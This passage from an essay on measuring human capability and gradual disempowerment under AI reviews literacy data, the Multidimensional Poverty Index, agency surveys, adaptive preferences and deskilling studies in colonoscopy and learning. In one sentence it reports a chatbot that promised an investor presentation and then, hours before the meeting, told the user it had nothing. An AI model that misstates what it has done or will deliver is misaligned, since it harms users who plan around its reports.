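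Over roughly a decade, average literacy improved significantly only in Denmark and Finland, and it stagnated or fell in every other country surveyed. In the United States, the share of adults at the lowest literacy level rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Adults in most of these countries had meanwhile spent more years in education, so the HDI's schooling figures can rise while people's skills fall.

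AI can't explain much of this, because most of the interviews took place within months of ChatGPT's release. If literacy has fallen again by the next round, researchers will have to separate the effect of AI from a decline already under way, and they will have few data points because the OECD repeats the survey only about once a decade.

The survey is still the closest thing to an official measure of unaided ability, because people take it without AI. But it covers only general skills, so Ines, the translator who can no longer work fast enough without a model, would probably score as well as ever.

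### The Multidimensional Poverty Index

National averages can hide that the same people are doing badly in several ways at once. UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) avoids this by taking all its information about a household from a single survey. It uses a four-step method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed.

1. Set a deprivation cutoff for each indicator. A household is deprived in drinking water, for example, if it has no safe source within a 30-minute round trip on foot.
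2. Give each indicator a weight. The MPI has ten indicators. Nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling and school attendance each have a weight of 1/6. Electricity, sanitation, drinking water, housing, cooking fuel and assets each have a weight of 1/18.
3. Add up the weights of each household's deprivations and set a poverty cutoff. The MPI treats everyone in a household as poor if the total is at least 1/3.
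4. Multiply *H*, the share of people who are poor, by *A*, the average deprivation score among the poor. The result is the adjusted headcount ratio, *M*₀ = *H* × *A*.

UNDP illustrates the calculation with 20 people in four invented households. A family of four has lost a child and cooks with solid fuel, which gives it a score of 1/6 + 1/18, or 22%. That is below the cutoff, so the family doesn't count as poor. The other three households do. One has seven members and a score of 72%, one has five members and a score of 39%, and one has four members and a score of 50%. *H* is therefore 16/20, or 80%, *A* is about 56%, and *M*₀ is 0.45. If the household with a score of 50% also lost its clean water, *H* would not change, because it only counts who is poor, but *A* would rise to about 58% and *M*₀ to 0.46.

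UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion people in 108 countries as multidimensionally poor, or 18.9% of those countries' population. The number of poor people has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010. Changes can take a long time to reach the figures. The 2026 edition added new surveys from only 13 countries, and the 2024 edition still relied on a 2014 survey for China.

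Ines scores zero on the MPI, as she did five years ago, and so do nearly all her neighbours. The cutoffs are much too low to detect relative disempowerment. The method is more promising than the indicators because it isn't limited to measures such as toilets and cooking fuel. Researchers could apply the same four steps to abilities that AI puts at risk.

### Achievements as stand-ins for capabilities

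UNDP describes each part of the HDI as a proxy for capabilities. Life expectancy and nutrition record functionings, meaning what people have achieved, while income and electricity are resources. Indices use these measures mainly because a surveyor can observe whether someone is undernourished but can't observe the options that person turned down.

For basic needs, how people live is usually a good proxy for what they are able to do. Hardly anyone chooses to lose a child or drink dirty water, so people who do almost certainly had no alternative. Sen's example of a person who chooses to fast is a rare exception. The proxy is much worse for the abilities that AI affects, since someone who prefers to let a model write her letters looks the same as someone who has forgotten how to write them. Such cases become more common as a society grows richer.

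*Beyond Outcomes* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the HDI and related indices. It points out that income per person doesn't distinguish security earned through stable, meaningful work from security received through transfers. The paper proposes a Human Capability Metric with separate parts for life span, productive work, reproduction and agency. The metric would express losses of agency in years, much as health statisticians count years lost to illness. A person who lives for 20 years under conditions that take away 30% of her agency would lose six years.

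The agency part has three components: whether people lack personal means such as literacy, whether their institutions restrict them, and whether they hold back despite having the means and the rights. The third would be the most useful for studying AI, but the paper considers it the hardest to measure, because a researcher has to find out whether someone who doesn't take part would rather not or feels unable to. The 30% in the example is also invented, as nobody has yet estimated such weights for agency. The paper warns that surveys are least reliable in the most repressive countries.

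### Asking people about control

Researchers can ask people directly what they could do and who decides. Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, reviewed the questions available at the time and found that the most common approach was to use assets such as land, literacy or a radio as a sign of agency. She gives a counterexample in which two people have the same land and tools, but only one has the working life they want. That person loves farming, while the other wants to play the guitar in the city and stays only because his parents are old.

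Other questions address agency itself. Some come from the World Bank's *Moving Out of Poverty* study, psychologists' work on autonomy, and the Demographic and Health Surveys, which include interviews with women in poorer countries. The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index and ICECAP-A, a short British questionnaire on adults' capabilities, came out later, in 2012. The World Values Survey has run since 1981. The sample questions here are paraphrases.

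| Instrument | Sample question | Coverage | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder of power (*Moving Out of Poverty*) | On which of ten steps do you stand, from completely powerless to having a lot of power and rights? | 15 countries | Once |
| Demographic and Health Surveys | Who usually decides about your health care: you, your partner, both of you or someone else? | About 90 low- and middle-income countries | About every five years |
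| Relative Autonomy Index | How far do you do this because someone makes you? | Separate research projects | No fixed schedule |
| Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index | How far could you make your own decisions about farming if you wanted to? | Farming households in dozens of countries | Often at the start and end of a project |
| ICECAP-A | Are you able to be independent completely, in many things, in a few things or not at all? | Mainly health research | No fixed schedule |
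| World Values Survey | From 1 to 10, how much choice and control do you have over how your life turns out? | More than 60 countries in the 2017–22 round | About every five years |

The World Values Survey has the longest history and covers rich countries as well as poor ones, but its single number for a whole life is hard to interpret. Alkire raises this problem with the ladder of power. One person may be thinking of her boss when she answers and another of his government, and someone can have a lot of say at home and none at work. Ines might choose 7 because her family life is happy, and a researcher would learn nothing about the platform.

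The Demographic and Health Surveys are more specific, asking who decides about a woman's own earnings, her partner's earnings, health care, large purchases, daily purchases and visits to relatives. But the answer options list only people as decision-makers. A woman whose AI agent does the household shopping would probably say that she decides, even if she never looks at the order.

These are questions about control, which Alkire distinguishes from what Sen calls effective power. People have effective power when things turn out a certain way because they would have chosen it, whoever makes the decision. In the town whose AI-run water board cuts leaks and bills, the residents have effective power only if the board would have acted differently had they wanted something else. In 2008 Alkire found hardly any surveys that measured effective power. She suggested adapting the work of the psychologist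 Albert Bandura, who asks people how confident they are that they can achieve something themselves, through others who act on their behalf, or as a group. AI assistants make it far more common for people to act through others, while gradual disempowerment mainly threatens their ability to achieve things as a group.

Someone who doesn't make a decision may also be glad not to. One remedy Alkire reports is to follow up by asking whether the person could make the decision if they wanted to. The agriculture index uses such questions and applies the Alkire-Foster method to combine the results. A woman counts as empowered if she reaches an adequate level in at least 80% of the weighted indicators. The index is close to a real capability measure, though it was designed for farms.

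The Relative Autonomy Index measures why people do what they do. Respondents rate how far they do something because they have to, because they would otherwise feel guilt or shame, because they think it important, and because it fits their wider view of their life. A common version gives these ratings weights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Suppose Ines rates her reasons for translating from 1 to 5. Five years ago she might have answered 2, 1, 4 and 5, for a score of 9. Now that the platform sets her terms, she might answer 5, 1, 3 and 2, for a score of −4, even though her income has not fallen. Her colleague who signs whatever a chatbot gives him would still score well, because he enjoys his work and doesn't know about the errors.

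None of these instruments specifies whether people should count what they can do only with AI's help. When Ines answers the ICECAP-A question about being independent, she could reasonably think of the Danish manuals she can now take on, or of what would happen if the company closed her account. Researchers would have to ask separately about what people can do with AI and without it.

### What people expect from AI

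UNDP also asked about AI specifically in its *2025 Global Survey AI and Human Development* (2025), which covers more than 21,000 people in 21 countries with 63% of the world's population. Interviewers reached most of them by telephone between November 2024 and January 2025, according to UNDP's *AI in the Eyes of the World*. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) notes that about 20% of respondents already used AI, and that around two-thirds of respondents in countries below the highest HDI group expected to use it in education, health or work.

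The answers about jobs are harder to reconcile. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* reports that half of respondents thought their jobs could be automated and six in ten expected AI to help their employment, while only 13% believed it could cause job losses. People may think that a machine can take over their job and leave them with a better one, or the wording may have influenced them. Either way, these answers are forecasts, which show what people hope for but not what they have gained or lost.

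The survey also has limited precision within countries. With about 1,000 respondents in each, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a repeat survey could miss a change of 3 or 4 points. A slow loss might therefore go undetected for several years.

### Adaptive preferences

A more basic objection to all these surveys is that people get used to having less. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster took the standard example from Aesop, whose fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as a Stoic might. The fox changes his mind without noticing, and would probably change it back if he could reach the grapes.

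Sen, who was more concerned with poverty and inequality, cites a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty widows did, although widows were a notably deprived group. A statistician who relied on those answers would have recommended medical care for the widowers rather than the widows.

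Nussbaum pointed out that many people never give up a desire, as the fox did with the grapes, because they never had it. A woman who grew up believing that a wife must put up with violence hasn't given up an earlier hope of safety. Adaptation also isn't always bad, as when a child stops wishing to fly like a bird. Nussbaum therefore argued that we can't identify harmful adaptation from its psychology alone. We also need an independent view of what people are entitled to, which her list of capabilities is partly meant to provide.

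Her point seems especially relevant to a loss that takes decades. People who remember writing without AI, or a government that responded to protests, may miss them, but people born later would have no such memories. People in 2025 might rate their control over their lives at 7 out of 10, and their children might give the same answer in 2050. The parents may have compared themselves with citizens who could remove a government, and the children with neighbours as powerless as they are.

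Asking about motives doesn't solve the problem either. Alkire describes research in Kerala, India, in which most women deeply valued their household duties as part of being a good and responsible woman, so they would have scored as autonomous. The researchers wondered how far these values had adapted to social norms and to the women's slim chance of avoiding the work.

### Fifty-one daily chatbot users

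In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how daily chatbot users see their own agency. Between April and July 2025, 51 participants in New York, Berlin and Singapore kept video diaries of their AI use and gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work. Twelve gave another interview.

Participants most often said that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. The paper sorts the gains into five kinds: completing tasks, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating complex systems and institutions. Participants reported the last kind least often, and it usually meant coping with an institution rather than changing it. For example, a father in Singapore learned enough about autism services to judge whether his son's clinicians knew their work. Few people felt that AI gave them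 any influence over the labour market, government or technology. A German actor spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

Many also feared they were losing abilities. One American was delighted with how AI helped him analyse data, but caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Others were afraid of becoming dependent. Neither these worries nor serious failures made them plan to use AI less. One business owner's chatbot said it would produce an investor presentation, then told her ten hours before the meeting that it had nothing. She kept using it because she felt AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

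People whose lives were unstable and who had little support from family, friends or the state reported the largest gains. AI may really have helped them most, since they had the most unmet needs, but they also had the least to compare it with. One woman said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She felt more agency even though she had fewer people to turn to.

The study can't show whether anyone's abilities rose or fell. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory and that a small sample of enthusiastic early users doesn't represent the population. Google funded the research and employs several of the researchers, so the positive findings should be treated with caution. There is less reason to doubt the participants' fears, which a company that sells a chatbot would have little interest in exaggerating.

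### The case for still asking

A single question about control would have classified most of these users as empowered. Relying on that answer alone would be a serious mistake, as would trusting users' approval of conversations that left them with false beliefs. But the same people described their fears and sense of powerlessness when interviewers asked about them. Their preferences had not adapted so far that they couldn't see a loss, and separate questions about work, thinking and institutions revealed concerns that an overall rating would have hidden.

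People also adapt their feelings more readily than their knowledge of plain facts. A woman may say she is content with her marriage and still answer accurately that she can't visit her sister without permission. Researchers can therefore ask people what they could do, who could stop them, and when they last tried, and rely less on whether they are satisfied. They can also test for Elster's sour grapes by making the missing option available. If a town offers residents a real vote on its water board and many take part, their earlier lack of interest probably reflected what was available to them.

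The strongest reason to ask people what they value is that no test can reveal it. Alkire separates ability, which is being able to do things that people are assumed to have reason to value, from autonomy, which is being able to act on what they themselves value. An index that measured only ability would give the farmer and the frustrated guitarist the same score. It might also record a loss whenever someone gladly gave up doing their own taxes.

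People can't reliably report whether they still have a skill they no longer use. Ines may believe that she could go back to translating from scratch within a week, and she may be wrong. A survey about such skills is therefore most useful alongside a test. Suppose 80% of translators say, year after year, that they could work without AI, while the share who pass an unaided test falls from 75% to 50%. The survey alone would suggest that nothing had changed, but the two results together show that translators are losing a skill without realising it.

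## Skill loss: does ability without AI still count?

Translators who fail an unaided test can still deliver good translations if a model drafts them. Some people would say these translators have lost a capability, because their unaided ability has fallen. Others count only what people can do with the tools they have, and by that standard most of these translators can do more than before.

The definition of a capability seems to favour counting ability with AI. Sen's cyclist can get about because he owns a bicycle, and an assessment of his capabilities includes what he can do with it. An AI model is also a resource, so whatever a person can really achieve with it belongs in her set of achievable functionings. Anyone who wants to count unaided ability as well has to show that losing a skill shrinks this set in a way the tool doesn't make up for.

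### Navigating by the stars

*Who's in Charge?* uses the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. The paper calls this deskilling but not disempowerment. On this view, losing a skill disempowers people only if sound beliefs, value judgments or actions depend on it. A navigator with GPS still knows where she is and can go where she wants.

That seems right about GPS, but it is an easy case because it rarely fails, a navigator can check it against a coastline without knowing any astronomy, and she still chooses the destination. Someone who can't follow a contract without a model's summary can't tell whether the summary is right, and she may sign something she would have refused. The argument from GPS is strongest for skills whose results people can check by other means.

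The answer also depends on how we describe the functioning. GPS completely replaces the old skill if the functioning is "reaching port", but not at all if it is "finding one's own way across the sea", as it might be for someone who sails for pleasure. The capability approach allows both descriptions because it counts whatever people have reason to value doing, so we would have to ask the sailor which one she cares about.

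### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments can show whether using AI changes what people do later without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The people who had used AI solved 57% of these on average, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more, 20% compared with 11%.

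The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped participants who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with AI could meet the second requirement by copying answers. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining unaided group was probably better at fractions than the AI group to begin with.

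The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the unaided group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, with 201 people and reading comprehension questions, found a gap of 76% against 89%.

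How people used the AI seems to matter a good deal. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the unaided group. But people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the people. Those who said they never used it solved 89%, well above the unaided group. Having an AI and not using it is unlikely to improve anyone's fractions, so they were probably more motivated from the start.

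The sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, which is too little time for people to forget how to subtract fractions. Participants also knew that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and someone who has just had 11 instant answers may see little reason to work out the twelfth. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort.

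This is a change in willingness more than in skill, but it still lowers a person's real chance of success, so a measure that accounts for people's habits, like Heitzig and Potham's, would register it. However, these experiments can't rule out that the effect wears off by the next morning, or that it would disappear if people were paid ten dollars for a correct answer.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

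Colonoscopy offers better evidence about skills that people have used for decades. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

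Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who averaged almost 28 years' experience. From late 2021, the centres did colonoscopies with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after.

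Three other teams have studied the same kind of tool. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 US veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that were still waiting for it.

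| Study | Ability measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Unaided, while doctors used AI on other days | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Aided, then unaided after the AI was removed | Unaided detection of polyps of 5 mm or more was 29.7% before and 30.0% after |
| Okumura and colleagues | Aided and unaided, over three years | No decline in unaided detection |
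| Dominitz and colleagues | Aided only | Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where there was no AI |

Only the Polish study found a loss, and critics have questioned its result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas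 found per examination didn't fall.

On days when the AI was on, doctors at the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. That is 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months, which suggests that AI helped, but 3.1 points lower than these doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, infers that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in them who worked without it had already grown used to having it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also have lowered both the aided and unaided rates.

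The Norwegian result is reassuring but not decisive. Pedersen and colleagues, who include Mori, suggest the Polish loss may be temporary. They measured unaided ability after the AI had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Their study is also too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

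The Japanese study counts against the idea that working with AI on some days weakens doctors on others, since the centre used rooms with and without AI throughout. However, the doctors' three years of ordinary experience might have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Replying to letters about that study, Budzyń and two co-authors described it as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. The loss seems possible, and more likely to be a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge.

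The American study can't settle this because it has no record of which examinations used the AI, but it is the best evidence of what doctors gain from having the tool. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the veterans' health service has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. If detection rose by 4.2 percentage points across those facilities, doctors would find adenomas in about 10,000 more patients a year.

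Suppose that American doctors did lose six points of unaided detection, as the Polish doctors seemed to. If the AI works in a share *p* of examinations, then

average detection = *p* × 54.9% + (1 − *p*) × 44.7%

Average detection is higher than the original 50.7% as long as the AI works at least 59% of the time. If it works 99% of the time, average detection is 54.8%, and the lost skill does patients almost no harm. Jason Dominitz compares the devices to blind-spot indicators in cars. Drivers who rely on the indicators may have more accidents without them, but the indicators may also prevent accidents.

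The calculation is a strong argument for counting aided ability, but it assumes that the AI fails occasionally and at random. A cyberattack could disable the AI in every clinic for a month, and all the patients examined that month would be worse off than if the clinics had never bought it. Their harm would barely change an average taken over many years.

### Calculators, accountants and pilots

The record of older tools is mostly encouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators got better at calculation and problem solving. Another review combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

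The calculator studies are the more relevant of the two because they tested a particular skill. But they took place in classrooms, where teachers could decide what students still had to work out for themselves, and someone using a chatbot at home has no teacher to do this. In older adults, the causation may be reversed, since people whose memory is failing may well give up their devices. A test for impairment would also miss the loss of a specialised skill like Ines's.

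Some skills seem to fade when people stop practising them. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for over a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software wasn't AI, but the accountants had relied on it for far longer than anyone has used a chatbot. Margondai and colleagues also mention research in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory and lost more of it over three years.

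Findings differ on which skills pilots lose first. In the research that Margondai and colleagues cite, pilots who relied on automation could still handle the aircraft well but became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues cite another study in which manual flying skills declined. If the first finding holds more generally, people who rely on AI would be less able to step in when it fails, because stepping in requires diagnosing the problem and deciding how to respond.

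Generative AI may also differ from earlier tools. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves its user to work out what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do the whole assignment. Margondai and colleagues consider this concern plausible but find little good evidence for it so far. The record of earlier tools gives us reason to doubt that AI will make people less intelligent in general, but it doesn't show that they will still be able to do the specific tasks they hand over to it.

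### Skills that people never learn

A skill can disappear from a profession without anyone losing it. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members who can all work without AI, and each year 25 of them retire and are replaced by newcomers who never learn to do so. After 20 years, only half the profession will be able to work without AI. A researcher who tested the same people every year would see no change. To detect the decline, she would have to compare each year's newcomers with earlier ones at the same stage of their careers.

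Most experiments on AI and skill are about learning. Lenharo reports on an experiment at Anthropic in which Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. They had produced code they didn't fully understand, but they hadn't forgotten anything they already knew.

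Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which secondary school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version of the assistant designed as a tutor did less harm. This fits the better results of people who asked for hints. The experiment is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided which assistant each student got.

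In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles and, unlike Liu and colleagues, paid them for correct solutions. Participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the position of one object and deducted part of a point, and the deduction was smaller for some participants than for others. The final analysis covered 124 people.

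In the final phase, people who had earlier worked without AI placed 1.95 more correct objects per minute than at the start, compared with 1.66 more for the expensive-AI group and 1.32 more for the cheap-AI group. Cheap AI therefore seems to have slowed learning by about a third, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the cheap-AI and no-AI groups isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-AI group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the no-AI group.

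People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help learned more, although participants who like puzzles may both think longer and learn more. The number of requests didn't predict how much people learned. Wu and colleagues also used people's scores in the middle phase to predict their final scores, and the predictions were too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. An employer who judges a trainee by her work with AI could likewise overestimate what she can do without it, and a capability index that records only aided ability could have the same error.

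Some evidence suggests instead that training with AI may improve unaided skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Over their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. But detection rates among trainees can range from 14% to 36%, so a gap of five points between two groups of three may be due to differences between the individual doctors.

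AI may plausibly teach some skills well. The colonoscopy tool points at something on the screen and leaves the doctor to decide what it is, so trainees get practice with feedback, whereas the assistants in the experiments with fractions and puzzles gave away all or part of the solution. An editorial on the American study (summarised in Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*) warns that trainees could come to depend even on a tool that only points, and that it could hide their weaknesses until somebody removes it.

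### Which skills to keep

On the resource view, a skill matters as long as somebody will pay for it, and the engineers' poor quiz results would matter only if they led to lower pay or fewer jobs. On the control view, people need skills so that they can overrule an AI system and take back its work. Not everyone needs them, and a hospital with ten endoscopists might manage if three could work well without AI. But if each doctor sensibly lets the skill lapse because colleagues still have it, the hospital may end up with nobody who has it.

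The situational view requires people to keep a different set of skills. They could give up long division or navigation by the stars, but they would still need to be able to follow an argument, notice a suspicious claim and recognise whether a letter expresses what they mean. These skills would be necessary even with reliable AI, because a model that never makes a factual mistake still can't settle what its user values, and a user who can't judge its drafts can't tell it what to change.

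The capability view should, I think, start from aided ability.

 Most people want the result and not the skill, and it would be odd to record a loss when patients get better care. But unaided skill still matters on this view for two reasons. The first is that AI may be missing, which makes a skill more valuable the likelier a failure is and the more harm it would do. (Whether someone might withdraw the AI on purpose matters too.)

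The other reason is that people often need the skill to use AI well. In the American study, AI didn't help doctors find sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can also become cancerous. A doctor who looks only where the software draws a box will miss many of these, and Zhou mentions an experiment where doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. The engineers who used AI were worst at finding errors, which is the skill they would need to check its code. In such cases a fall in unaided ability eventually lowers aided ability too, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to measure both.

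The value of checking an AI's work depends on how good the AI is. If a model became so reliable that people's corrections mostly made its work worse, the skill of correcting it would be worth little while the model was running. People would still need to verify that it was that reliable, but a few expert auditors could do this for everyone.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, take a similar position. They prefer to speak of "skill reallocation", because a doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps can spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent, degraded or misleading. They recommend that hospitals record performance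 with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

The drawback of such practice is that patients examined without AI lose its help. If AI raises the detection rate by 4.2 percentage points and a clinic switches it off for one examination in 20, about two patients in every 1,000 will go home with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest simulations, which would avoid this problem if skills practised on a simulator carry over to real patients.

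## Dependence: what an ability is worth if someone else can withdraw it

Regular practice with the AI switched off can keep a skill alive, but people who keep their skills can still depend on an AI provider. Suppose a clinic's doctors examine patients as well as ever without AI, but its bookings, records and insurance forms all run through one company's model. If the company triples its price, the clinic has to pay or stop seeing patients. An engineer who has forgotten long division but keeps three calculators in a drawer has lost a skill, yet no company can take away his ability to divide by changing its terms.

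Price is only one risk. A service can fail, its owner can close a user's account, and users may not notice when a new version behaves differently under the same name.

### Secure functionings

In their book *Disadvantage* (2007), the philosophers Wolff and de-Shalit modified the capability approach to account for such risks. They argue that people need a "genuine opportunity for secure functioning", so two equally well-housed families are not equally well off if a landlord could evict one of them next month. In *On Fertile Functionings*, a reply to Nussbaum, they argue that security matters because people want to be able to sustain what they have and to be free from worry about losing it. Nussbaum adopted the idea under the name "capability security".

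A person can be at risk without being worried. A freelancer who has never read her AI provider's terms may feel safe, but she is no less likely to lose her account than one who worries about it. A survey about anxiety would miss her, so researchers have to measure the risk itself.

In an essay on disability, Wolff says people's opportunities depend on their own abilities, their money and property, and the social and material structure around them. Ines, the translator whose clients accept files only from one platform, could become more secure through any of these. She could improve her skill by rebuilding her speed. Without any more skill, she could save enough to live on while she finds new clients, or benefit from a rule that made the platform accept outside files.

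### The generous ruler

Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, goes further and argues that an ability someone holds only by another's favour is not a capability. On his account, people are free when what happens depends on what they prefer. Their freedom can't depend on having the right preference, because then a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. By the same reasoning, it can't depend on someone else's goodwill, or a servant could free himself by flattering his master.

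Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who spends his fortune on his poor subjects, perhaps on a whim. He gives them food, excellent teachers and cheap helicopter travel, and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. The subjects can expect to live well, and nobody forces them to accept any of it. Pettit concludes that they still lack the capability to live well, because the ruler could stop whenever he liked, however likely he is to continue. In a second version, they can improve their prospects by fawning on him and his family, which Pettit expects most readers to find repellent.

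People can still rely on others to do things for them. The police protect a citizen's freedom by preventing muggings, even though she gives them no orders, because citizens could force them to change if they stopped doing this. An AI agent that manages a household's money could serve its owner's freedom in the same way. Much depends on what happens when the owner and the agent's supplier want different things. The supplier has a reason to give in if customers can easily leave, but if they can't, it is in much the same position as the ruler. Pettit accepts that this kind of dependence comes in degrees.

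Sen replied in the same *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy* (2001). Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* recounts Sen's example of a disabled woman who needs help to leave her house. Pettit's tradition, called "republican", defines freedom as having no master.

| Her situation | Capability view | Republican view |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps her | Unable to go out | Unfree |
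| Volunteers always help her | Able to go out | Unfree |
| Well-paid staff have to obey her | Able to go out | Free |

Sen argues that the volunteers make a large difference to the woman's life, which a measure that counted only republican freedom would miss. Qizilbash replies on behalf of both sides that the capability view can also distinguish the volunteers from the staff. If depending on goodwill damages the woman's self-respect, she lacks something valuable that Nussbaum's list includes. But if she has stopped minding her dependence, the measure no longer distinguishes the two, even though the volunteers could still leave.

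Sen seems right that an index should record what people can do today, even if they depend on someone's favour to do it. But it should record separately how secure each capability is. A capability is secure only if neither chance nor another person's decision is likely to end it, so a researcher needs to know both how often access fails and who could withdraw it. Suppose the volunteers miss 1 day in 100, while the staff miss 5 because of illness. The volunteers are more reliable, but the woman has no say over whether they stay.

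### Four goals alone, twelve more with AI

The goal-attainment measure from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which adds up squared chances of success and takes the logarithm, shows how much an average can hide. Suppose a woman could attain eight goals for certain before AI, which gave her 3 bits of power. Today she can attain only four of them alone. She needs AI for the other four and for eight new ones. If the AI is available with probability *p*, then

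power = log₂(4 + 12*p*²)

With perfect access she has 4 bits of power, and with 90% access she has about 3.8. Her power falls below the 3 bits she had before only if access drops below about 58%. By this measure, even a rather unreliable AI has made her more powerful.

However, on any given day she has either 4 bits or 2. If all twelve goals depend on one service, one failure removes all of them and leaves her with half of what she could do before AI. The formula can't show this because it uses only the separate chance of attaining each goal. It would also give 3.8 bits if she used twelve unrelated tools that each failed one day in ten. With those tools, she would lose all twelve goals on the same day about once in a trillion days, compared with about once in ten days with one service.

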